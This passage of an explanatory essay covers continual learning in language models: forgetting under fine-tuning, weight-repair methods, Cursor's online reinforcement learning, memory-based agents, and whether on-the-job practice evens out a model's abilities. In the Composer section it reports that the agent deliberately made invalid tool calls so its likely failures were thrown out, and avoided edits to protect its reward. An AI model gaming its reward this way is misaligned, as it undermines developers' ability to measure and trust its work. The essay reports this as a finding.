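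The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, changing only 500 memory slots per step. Its score on a separate test of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning at the same amount learned. Some of the advantage came from training the memory with a simpler algorithm, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same algorithm.

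The list of background lookups stays fixed, so it does not protect facts the model learned after the list was made. The model still accumulated facts in the experiment, but 1,000 steps of 500 slots each can update at most half the memory. A model that learned for years would have to reuse slots much more often.

The method also needs a model with memory slots. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion weights by replacing three of its layers. This damaged the model, which needed a round of general training to recover before learning anything new. The team then compared two rules for choosing slots. The original rule preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions, and a new rule based on KL divergence did better with another.

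Hope, an experimental design from Google based on an idea called Nested Learning, has several memory parts that learn at different speeds. Some change quickly with the current text, while others change rarely. This resembles the division between the hippocampus and the neocortex that McClelland and colleagues described. But slow learning alone only delays the damage, as happened in the model with two weights, and in their account the brain also relies on replay.

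### Repair after the damage

If damage has already happened, the simplest repair is to average the old and new weights. Aiming for a more precise repair, Abro and Tahir subtract the old weights from the new ones, then use singular value decomposition to break each table of changes into simple patterns ranked by strength. They keep only the patterns above a cut-off, which for a square table is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one table from a Llama model, they kept only 30 of the 3,072 patterns.

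They reason that learning a task produces a few strong patterns, while random variation between training examples produces many weak ones that are useless and disturb other abilities. The repair needs no examples or further training and takes at most three minutes on one graphics processor for models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

They tested it on two models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks, using nine tests of other abilities. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55 by at least that much. The repair recovered 81% of the losses on average and kept 73% of the gains. Simple averaging recovered 76% and kept 56%. In the medical example, the repaired model scored 75.5% on medicine and 71.0% on the other nine tests, both higher than before fine-tuning. Averaging scored almost the same, with 75.4% and 71.2%.

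Across the 14 fine-tuned models, repair kept 97% of the score on the trained task. This overstates how much of the new learning survived, because the score includes what a model could already do before fine-tuning. On the medical questions, the original Qwen's score was already 84% of the fine-tuned model's.

The repair's success doesn't prove the explanation for it, because averaging halves strong and weak patterns alike and repairs nearly as much of the damage. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in OLMo by removing the strongest pattern from each table, which is the pattern Abro and Tahir's method keeps. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right. New facts may hide old ones through a strong shared shift, while other kinds of training may do their damage in the weak patterns. A method that repairs one kind of damage could then fail to repair the other.

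*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small side network that corrects the model's internal signal just before the next-token prediction. A gate sets the strength of the correction for each prompt, close to 1 for general requests and close to 0 for the specialist task.

A second network produces the side network's weights from the differences between the fine-tuned model's internal signals and the base model's on 150 general prompts. It was trained on nine other fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Repairing a new model takes less than a minute and adds about 0.13% to its size, but someone must first fine-tune and repair those nine versions.

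The repaired models kept 99.5% of their score on the specialist tasks. The table shows how they did on general tests, averaged over three specialists: one for classifying contract clauses, one for recognizing spoken commands and one for reading comprehension.

| | Qwen base | Qwen fine-tuned | Qwen repaired | Llama base | Llama fine-tuned | Llama repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tests | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
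| Science questions (ARC) | 51.4 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 54.7 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 63.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 8.9 | 22.9 |

The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average, but their scores on individual tests differed from the originals. Qwen ended up 12 points better at science questions than it had ever been and 23 points worse at writing short programs. Fine-tuning had not lowered the science score, so that gain can't be recovery. A likely explanation is that the repair networks trained on questions from the same collections as the tests, with a substitute for one of the programming tests. The average therefore combines newly taught abilities with old ones that were not fully restored.

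### Do the safeguards decide what survives?

If a safeguard needs a list of things to keep, abilities missing from the list may go unprotected. Sparse memory fine-tuning, for example, uses web text as the background for judging which memory slots are free to overwrite. A slot that is rarely used for web text looks free, even if it is essential for something web text rarely contains, such as refusing a dangerous request or writing in a little-used language. Such abilities could therefore be lost without anyone deciding that they are unimportant.

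An ability on the list isn't guaranteed protection either. The *HyperRepair* training data included over 21,000 questions for the broad knowledge test, yet repaired Llama models scored 31.7% on it, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The best evidence against the argument is that methods with no list can protect abilities nobody had in mind. Abro and Tahir used no safety data, but their repair restored much of the safety behaviour that fine-tuning had changed. Training Llama on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. Training Qwen on another task raised its refusals of harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered them to 4.0%. The original weights contain all the model's earlier abilities, so moving back towards them can help restore any of those abilities, including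 ones nobody tested.

The repair does not always help. Qwen refused 95.0% of harmful requests before medical fine-tuning, 99.5% after it and 91.5% after the repair. The drop below the original is small, and the original model's score varied from 95% to 97% between runs. Still, a repaired model's score can fall outside the range of the two models it came from, so it needs its own tests.

The evidence that the choice of safeguard shapes the profile is stronger. These are seven versions of the same Qwen model, the original and six that trained on the same medical questions:

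| | Medicine (trained) | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Science | Everyday events | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 93.0 | 53.2 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| No safeguard | 75.3 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 91.4 | 87.8 | 36.7 |
| Penalty on all changes | 74.9 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 63.7 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| Slower learning in important parts | 74.2 | 11.0 | 25.2 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 38.9 |
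| LoRA | 73.2 | 90.2 | 51.6 | 75.3 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| Averaging | 75.4 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 87.9 | 49.7 |
| Keeping strong patterns | 75.5 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 50.3 |

The penalty protected school mathematics, but the model lost 23 points in science, which had improved without any safeguard. Keeping the strong patterns preserved most of the mathematics ability and all of the gain in everyday events. Across all nine tests, the standard deviation of the scores is 17.4 points with the penalty and 17.6 with the strong patterns kept, so the two profiles are about equally uneven, but on different tests.

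Two safeguards, averaging and keeping the strong patterns, score less than five points apart on every test here, perhaps because both start from the same damaged model. After training on a different task, though, their scores on everyday events differed by 21 points.

A safeguard can even cause a loss that would not have happened without it. Qwen scored 50.6% on everyday events before it was trained on the pronoun puzzles. Full fine-tuning on the puzzles raised that score to 87.3%, but LoRA lowered it to 6.1%.

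Each of these results comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance. Others may reflect how the model formats its answers rather than what it knows. Without a safeguard, the medical model scored 1.1% on school mathematics but 26.4% on harder competition problems, which is hard to explain if it had simply forgotten how to calculate. It may have stopped writing answers in the format the easier test required.

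The best safeguard depends partly on the goal. Across all 14 fine-tuned models, LoRA avoided 86% of the damage but produced only 5% of the incidental improvements, so it ranks near the bottom of Abro and Tahir's ranking, which rewards both. A bank that has carefully tested a model and wants to add one skill without changing anything else might reasonably prefer LoRA. A team that looked only at the medical scores would have little basis for choosing among the six trained versions, which all scored between 73.2% and 75.5%. Their scores in school mathematics ranged from 1.1% to 94.0%.

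## What have systems that learn in use shown so far?

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose the material, trained the model and measured the result. A system that learns in use keeps changing, and its users supply the material. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, has publicly described two such systems.

### Training on what programmers accept

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it gets plenty of feedback.

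In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to others elsewhere in the code. The training is on-policy, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

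The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier for users to concentrate, but the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

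A separate filter could have done some of this without any risk of damaging the main model. Jain cites an outside analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which found that Copilot used a small additional model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor changed the main model's weights instead, because that model already represents a lot about the code.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Each round takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens of conversations and edits. The company turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, checks that the new version hasn't become worse on its tests, and releases it. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied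 follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor threw out any example in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

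Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in real use than in a simulation, because users who want their work done will notice them. That seems right for large changes in the main task. But Cursor caught the drop in editing because it was monitoring the editing rate, and a change in something the company doesn't monitor might go uncaught for much longer. The drop also shows that a model can get worse in practice without losing an ability. Composer could presumably still edit code but did so less often, much as Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed models' default behaviour.

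These figures all come from the company, and neither post gives margins of error or reports a test of any ability outside programming. Jain gives only the two figures for suggestions. Jackson and colleagues name only one of the tests they use to check new versions, Cursor's own programming benchmark, and give no scores. We can conclude that a popular product can update its weights several times a day and remain useful for its main purpose, but we can't tell whether the model has lost other abilities.

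### One passage after another

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL (self-adapting language models). A SEAL model reads a text, writes its own training material about it, and updates its weights on that material. When the researchers gave it a series of passages, its performance on questions about the earlier ones gradually declined as the updates accumulated, but it didn't collapse. They had not built in any protection for earlier learning, so later systems might forget less.

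SEAL took in one passage at a time, like the early networks that learned the ones and then the twos. Each update to Cursor's models mixes work from a great many users, so it probably does less damage to old programming skills. A model that learned from a single small office would be closer to SEAL.

### Measuring whether experience helps

A system's score can rise without any learning if later problems are easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system twice, once keeping its experience from problem to problem and once starting afresh each time. The system's gain is the difference between the two scores. So far, the team has tested only systems with fixed weights, which keep their experience as text in the context window or as stored notes.

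The benchmark has six tasks, each a series of problems with a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by working on them. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the system has learned is out of date. Experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

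To compare tasks with different scoring, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room there was for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, Claude Code scored 8.2 out of 40 on the database task without experience and 22.1 with it. That gain of 13.9 points is 44% of the 31.8 points it could have gained.

The highest average gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full transcript of its earlier work. Gains differed a lot between tasks, so the table gives the normalized gain on each one, calculated from the paper's totals, for three systems using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One keeps the full transcript, one keeps only notes it writes for itself, and the third, Claude Code, automatically condenses its history as it grows.

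| Task | Full transcript | Own notes | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 71% | 75% | 65% |
| Querying a database | 25% | 11% | 44% |
| Mapping radio channels | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Fixing bugs in two codebases | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Predicting survival from a disease | 7% | 16% | −13% |
| Playing poker | 3% | −25% | 7% |
| Average | 25% | 18% | 24% |

The same model learned a lot about furniture sales and almost nothing about its poker opponents. Without the sales task, the best average would fall from 25% to 16%. So experience can improve some abilities far more than others, even when it is available for every task.

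Experience also made systems worse in many cases. All 12 systems gained from it in sales, databases and radio, but 16 of the 36 results on the other three tasks were negative, some by less than the margin of error. The largest loss was in predicting survival, where GPT-5.4 with its own notes had a normalized gain of about −48%. In poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (each equal to the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands without experience, but only 115 when it kept notes. It won 340 with the full transcript, so the harm came from the notes rather than the earlier hands.

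Some systems overreacted to the most recent events. In the sales task, one agent revised its estimate of demand in New York down and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for a king-size bed frame. A year later it revised the estimate up and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580.

Asawa and colleagues also looked at the first problem in each new phase of a task, such as the period after the database changed. Any gain on that problem has to come from earlier phases. GPT-5.4 with a full transcript showed virtually no gain on these problems, so nearly all of its improvement came from adapting to the current phase. Each task has few such problems, so this result is less certain than the overall gains.

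### Do notes also trade old gains for new ones?

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, found that systems that rely on stored notes still forget, even though a new note doesn't overwrite anything. The context window has room for only a few stored experiences at a time. As the store grows, new experiences compete with old ones for that room, and the system may retrieve the wrong ones.

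They tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls by text. In the simple tasks, the agent has to put an object somewhere. In the cleaning tasks it has to put a clean object there, which usually means washing it first. The agent's weights stayed fixed. It stored either a full record of each attempt or a few general lessons from it. These are its success rates on the cleaning tasks:

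| Experience in memory | Full records | General lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% |
| 200 cleaning tasks | 80.5% | 65.5% |
| 200 cleaning tasks, then 200 simple ones | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| 200 simple tasks, then 200 cleaning ones | 71.0% | 72.0% |

With both kinds of memory, the agent got worse at cleaning tasks after it moved on to simple ones, although its score stayed well above its starting point. The test set seems to have had about 100 tasks, so a drop of 5.5 points is only five or six tasks.

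The order of tasks mattered more when the agent stored full records than when it stored general lessons. With full records, an agent that had stored simple tasks first was 9.5 points worse at cleaning tasks than one that had stored only cleaning tasks. The record of a simple task lists only taking the object, going to the place and putting it down, so an agent that follows it doesn't wash the object. With general lessons, the earlier experience helped.

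Hu and colleagues conclude that general lessons are safer to reuse. General lessons did lead to smaller losses, but the agent with full records still scored much higher in the third row of the table, at 75% against 62%. In a second simulated world, BabyAI, the corresponding scores were equal. The better kind of memory depends on how mixed the work is, so an agent that only does cleaning tasks should keep full records.

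The losses were concentrated where the agent was already weak. When the agent with full records had stored simple tasks first, it scored 4.6 points higher on cleaning tasks it could do without any memory, but 26.1 points lower on those it couldn't do alone. An agent that can already do a task tends to succeed whatever it retrieves, but one that needs help can easily follow a bad example. If this holds more widely, a badly matched memory would make an agent's abilities more uneven, because it would hurt most where the agent is weakest.

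Other experiments found similar interference between kinds of work. *LifeMem* (2026) presents a memory system for agents and tests how task order affects it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 44.1 when related tasks came together and 39.6 when the order was random. It recovered nearly half of the difference when it held new experiences until there were five of a kind and then stored them together. Office work is closer to the random order, since people switch between emails, invoices and meetings all day.

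A simple remedy is to keep the memories apart. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that repairs code and stores its lessons by type of task, so that lessons from one type can't affect its work on another. Over 27 randomly ordered series of tasks, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed, so the shared memory was slightly worse than not learning at all. But the agent has to know which type a new task belongs to, and a lesson that could help with several types helps with only one.

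How much memory helps also depends on how much the tasks have in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured how much experience agents carried over from one task to the next in coding, research and reasoning. They designed some series of tasks so that later ones could reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones, and compared these with ordinary series without planned overlap. In the planned series, some memory designs clearly picked up new things better than others. In the ordinary series, and on tasks kept out of the series, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse.

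A high score on a series with planned overlap could therefore mislead an employer. It would show that an agent can reuse experience that fits a task, but not that it will ignore experience that doesn't.

### Are context and notes enough?

Some people think AI models can learn a job without changing their weights, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes this case in detail. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that always stay in its context window, such as which language the company prefers, and longer documentation that it can look up when needed. If half of a million-token window were reserved for the current task, a model that did ten tasks a day and added 1,000 tokens of notes after each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, a newer model might be available, which could take over the notes and condense them.

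The essay also gives reasons to prefer notes to weight updates. A month of one employee's work is very little training data, and a company that has trained its own version of a model has to train again when a better model comes out, whereas the new model can use the existing notes.

The results from Continual Learning Bench support part of this argument. Models with fixed weights learned from experience, and keeping the full transcript worked better than most of the more elaborate systems. One of these systems, ACE, cost $62.80 per run and gained 8.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash with a full transcript cost $7.60 and gained 16.4%. The benchmark has not yet compared notes with weight updates, so these results don't show that notes work better.

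The essay also doesn't propose keeping the full transcript. That works for a few dozen problems, but a year of office work would not fit in the context window, so a model would have to rely on notes. The benchmark tested three models with both. Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with the transcript and 18.2% with its own notes, while GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% and 7.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and 9.4%, but that difference is within the margin of error. With Mem0, a system that automatically extracts and retrieves memories, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with the transcript. Condensed experience can therefore be as useful as the full transcript, but it was often less useful when the model wrote the notes itself.

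*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will improve as models get better at judging what a future copy will need to know. It suggests using reinforcement learning to train them, with one copy of the model doing a task and writing notes, and the reward depending on how well other copies then did with those notes. Most of the other copies' tasks would be similar to the first, but about a tenth would be very different. Including different tasks makes sense given the interference Hu and colleagues found, because it would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this training. Asawa and colleagues tested models released between December 2025 and April 2026, and later models may already write better notes. But greater general ability may not be enough, since Opus 4.7 gained less from its transcript than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

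The strongest argument for notes may be that deleting them undoes any harm they have done. A company can also sort notes by task, as in the code-repair experiment, and use each set only for work it suits. Weight updates are much harder to separate unless each set of lessons has its own adapter.

### Months of real use

Cursor has a model that learns from real users, but its posts contain no scores for abilities outside programming. Continual Learning Bench makes careful comparisons, but each series has 12 to 120 problems and the models' weights never change. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a longer test, with 934 questions over 44 workdays, but the workdays are simulated and the questions are all about command-line tasks. None of them tests a broad range of abilities before and after months of real deployment, which would be necessary to see whether learning in use makes a model's abilities more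 or less even.

The measurement would not be complicated. A company could save the model it released, wait six months, and give the old and new versions the same hundred or so tests that Harmon and colleagues used on fine-tuned models. It would also need to test each version with and without the notes the system had collected. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent with fixed weights still changes as it condenses its history, retrieves from a growing memory and revises old facts. Without both tests, a company whose agent got worse at arithmetic would not know whether to fix the weights or the notes.

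## Does practice on the job fill a model's gaps or sharpen its strengths?

Even if engineers solved forgetting, so that a model could work somewhere for a year without getting worse at anything, its abilities could still become more uneven, because some might improve far more than others. Whether they became more or less even would depend on which ones improved most.

### Skills that developers can't rehearse

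In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that learning at work would take models into areas their original training can't reach. AI companies use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, and this has made models very good at mathematics and programming. Patel observes that checking whether a model has ordered the right item online is just as easy, yet models have improved much more slowly at using a computer than at programming.

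He thinks this is partly because a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times from the same starting point. A thousand copies of a model can try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, but they can't all try the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for practice, but this currently takes a lot of work.

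For many other skills, nobody knows how to build a useful imitation. A court case or an election campaign may take months to produce a result, and no one can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. Patel thinks a model can learn such skills only from real work. Real work also shows what is happening inside an organization and which mistakes the model makes there. Today's models mostly don't learn from any of this, although he estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has studied endless cases but never done an internship.

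Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, further training would move what the model learned that week into its weights, perhaps by self-distillation. The model would improve at tasks adjacent to the ones it trained on before release, then at tasks adjacent to those, and so on. If he is right, many of a model's gaps are just tasks that its training has not covered yet.

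The main obstacle, as Patel acknowledges, is that models need far more examples than people do. He estimates that they learn about a millionth as efficiently during training. Cursor Tab gets enough data because all its users teach it the same thing. To learn the habits of a single office, though, a model would have to learn different things for different users. Patel has not seen a model trained this way do that, because one person's work provides too little data.

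Patel's most speculative answer is what he calls dreaming, in which the model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. He gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. It does so by playing dozens of simulated games for every step of the real one. As Patel notes, an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the lack of good simulations was the original problem. A model that has worked in the office would at least have more information about what to simulate than its developer did.

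### An example with five abilities

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across abilities, where zero is the human average. A model with z-scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in five abilities has an index of 1.41. The table shows how different changes affect the index.

| Change | New scores | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| The weakest rises to 0 | 2, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.4 | 1.02 |
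| The strongest rises to 3 | 3, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0.2 | 1.72 |
| The second and fourth swap | 2, −1, 0, 1, −2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| The fourth rises to 1.5 | 2, 1, 0, 1.5, −2 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

Filling the deepest gap makes the profile more even, and improving the greatest strength makes it less even. The swap leaves the index at 1.41, although one ability has risen by 2 points and another has fallen by 2. The last row shows that the index can also stay the same when the model becomes good at something it used to do badly and no ability gets worse.

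If one ability out of *N* improves by *d* points, the square of the index changes by:

change in J² = (2d / N) × (zᵢ − z̄) + d² × (N − 1) / N²

The second term is always positive, so improving an ability makes the profile more even only if that ability starts far enough below the mean. With five abilities, it has to start more than 0.4*d* below the mean. For example, raising the middle ability from 0 to 1 increases the index to 1.47.

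The formula assumes that practice improves only one ability. If the strongest ability gains a point and every other ability gains half a point, the index still rises, to 1.56. If the others also gain a full point, it stays at 1.41. So practice that improves every ability equally makes a model better but leaves its profile just as uneven. The profile becomes more even only if the weaker abilities gain more.

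### Who chooses the work?

A manager has good reason to give a model the work it already does fairly well. Suppose a model gets 80% of invoices right but only 20% of contract reviews, and its manager gives it 80 invoices and 20 contracts. It will get 64 invoices and 4 contracts right. If it learns only from approved work, as in Patel's example of the weekly thumbs up, it gets 16 lessons about invoices for every one about contracts. Even with 50 tasks of each kind, it would get four lessons about invoices for every one about contracts.

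These ratios measure practice, and the model may not improve most where it practices most. It has little left to learn about invoices, so the sixty-fourth lesson may add almost nothing, while four good contract reviews could help a lot. It could also learn from the 16 contracts it got wrong if someone explained the mistakes. A company that trained its model on failures would tend to make the model's abilities more even.

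Feedback is also much better for some tasks than for others. An accountant can find a wrong total the same afternoon, but a badly worded contract clause may do no harm until a dispute years later. Most office work produces no feedback as clear as a programmer accepting one of Cursor's suggestions. If the model forgets nothing, abilities that get no feedback stay roughly where they were while those that do get it improve.

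The gains may not spread far either. In the comparison by Harmon and colleagues, training on a huge amount of extra code did little to improve Qwen's other abilities. But this training happened before release, and a varied job might teach more transferable skills than code does.

### Can practice teach what a model can't do at all?

A model that never succeeds at a task may have nothing to reinforce. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the reward gives no direction for improvement. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. With eight independent attempts, the chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures depends on how often the model normally succeeds:

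| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

This kind of practice therefore teaches the model most on tasks where it sometimes succeeds. It would raise middling abilities and leave the worst ones behind. If the scores of 0 and −1 in the five-ability example both rose to 1, the profile would be 2, 1, 1, 1 and −2. The index would fall only to 1.36, because the weakest ability would still score −2.

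Guidance can help a model start learning from problems it can't yet solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers let a model make many attempts at each problem to find the ones just beyond its reach. They then gave it a little guidance on a few of these, so that training could reinforce the attempts that succeeded. Measured by the problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts, this improved on ordinary reinforcement learning more consistently. At work, a colleague who shows the model one good contract review might help in the same way, although the model would rarely get to review the same contract 256 times.

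Even when reinforcement learning works, researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two outcomes. Capability expansion means the trained model solves at least one problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means both models can solve a problem, but the trained one does so more reliably. Researchers can't run unlimited attempts, so they stop at a fixed number.

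*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test in which training raised the first-attempt success rate of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 percentage points. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the share it solved at least once fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. These scores match solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30, so the whole drop might be a single problem. That is too small a difference to support the report's claim of "decisive" evidence that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and finds essentially no new solutions.

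*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent that researches questions by searching for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the original model's best in sixteen. Most earlier work tested models on single answers, and an agent that can search step by step may have more to learn from practice. Still, sixteen attempts are not many, and the Qwen model in the smaller test was also ahead of its original at sixteen attempts but behind it at 64.

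*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training that rewards correct results with training that only makes a model's already likely answers more likely. In three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the second method gave limited gains in mathematics, while rewarding correct results could help much more. This is another reason to expect uneven progress at work, because without feedback on whether its answers are right, a model can become more confident but probably won't get much better.

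An employer may not care much whether practice gives a model a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. If the model goes from getting 30% of expense claims right to 90%, it has filled a gap, even if it could always have found the answer with enough attempts. The difference matters most for the model's weakest abilities, because there is almost nothing there for practice to make more reliable.

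### Shallow adaptation and deep skill

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI progress online, makes a distinction that helps explain why a model could learn a job well and still be uneven. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, gives it general but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative skill, but only in the narrow areas where developers apply it. He cites gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of how deep such skill can be. Because developers choose the areas by hand before release, he thinks the deep skills remain uneven.

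Continual learning could involve shallow adaptation to a job or the development of deep new skills. With shallow adaptation, a model in Georgetown's grants office would learn which portal to use and whom to call. Nesov thinks this could be valuable enough to visibly displace workers, but it would not by itself give the model deep skill in anything new. To develop such skill, the model would need something like automated reinforcement learning, in which it noticed a missing skill, built exercises for it and trained on them. Patel's dreaming would be one version of this.

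In the five-ability example, shallow adaptation might add half a point to every ability, which would leave the index at 1.41. Deep training might add two points to one ability. If the model or its employer used that training on the weakest ability, the index would fall to 1.02, but if they used it on whatever was easiest to score, the profile would probably become more uneven.

The line between the two levels is less clear than Nesov suggests. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues more than doubled a model's chemistry score through self-distillation, using worked examples and no reward. Chemistry is a substantial skill, though still only one subject.

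### A world bigger than the model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think it's unrealistic to expect a model to have room to learn every job. Their "big world hypothesis", as summarized by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best solution. Such an agent has to decide what to remember and what to give up, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Faster computers may not change this, because they also let an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to learn.

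Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, shows why a learner with little memory may do better to follow its local situation. Her simplest experiment has 20 places, ten black and ten white. An agent wanders between neighbouring places at random and sometimes looks at the colour. Before each look it has to predict what it will see, and its whole memory is one number, *w*. It turns this number into a probability of black, then corrects it after looking:

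probability of black = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

new w = old w + α × (colour seen − probability of black)

Black counts as 1 and white as 0, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 2 and *w* starts at 0, so the agent gives black a 50% chance. That chance rises to 73% after the agent sees black once and to 82% after it sees black again. If the agent then wanders into the white half and sees white, the chance drops to 47%.

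The best fixed answer is always 50%, since half the places are black. An agent that keeps adjusting does much better because its next place is usually the same colour as its last. The table gives the average loss (lower is better). The last column shows the adjusting agent's loss as the typical probability it gave to the correct colour.

| Share of steps spent looking | Loss, best fixed answer | Loss, adjusting agent | Typical probability for the correct colour |
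|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 64% |

This world never changes, so the advantage comes entirely from the agent's small memory and its tendency to stay nearby. Sutton, Koop and Silver had already made this point in 2007 in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, where they called such continual adjustment "tracking".

Koop also describes tests with Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned from 250,000 games against itself and then stopped learning. The other, a tracking program, started each game untrained and simulated 10,000 games from the current position before every move. The tracking program won 62.5% of their matches with the simplest description of the board and 86.5% with the most detailed. In one position, the fixed program would play in the centre, which is usually a good move, while the tracking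 program found the only winning move, which was near the corner.

Memory limits can't be the whole explanation, because the tracking program's lead grew as both programs got more detailed descriptions. Koop found this slightly surprising and suggested that, with the added detail, both programs played so well that a small advantage decided more games.

The best program combined long-term and short-term memory. On a larger board, against the program GnuGo at a weak setting, it won 32% of games, compared with 18% using only short-term memory and 5% using only long-term memory.

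Language models already have something like this combination, since their weights hold general knowledge and their context window holds the current situation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* compares the capacity of the two in Llama 3 70B. The weights come to about 0.075 bits per token of training text, while the context window stores 320 kilobytes per token, around 35 million times as much. Koop's experiments therefore support adapting to the local situation, but they don't show that a language model has to change its weights to do it.

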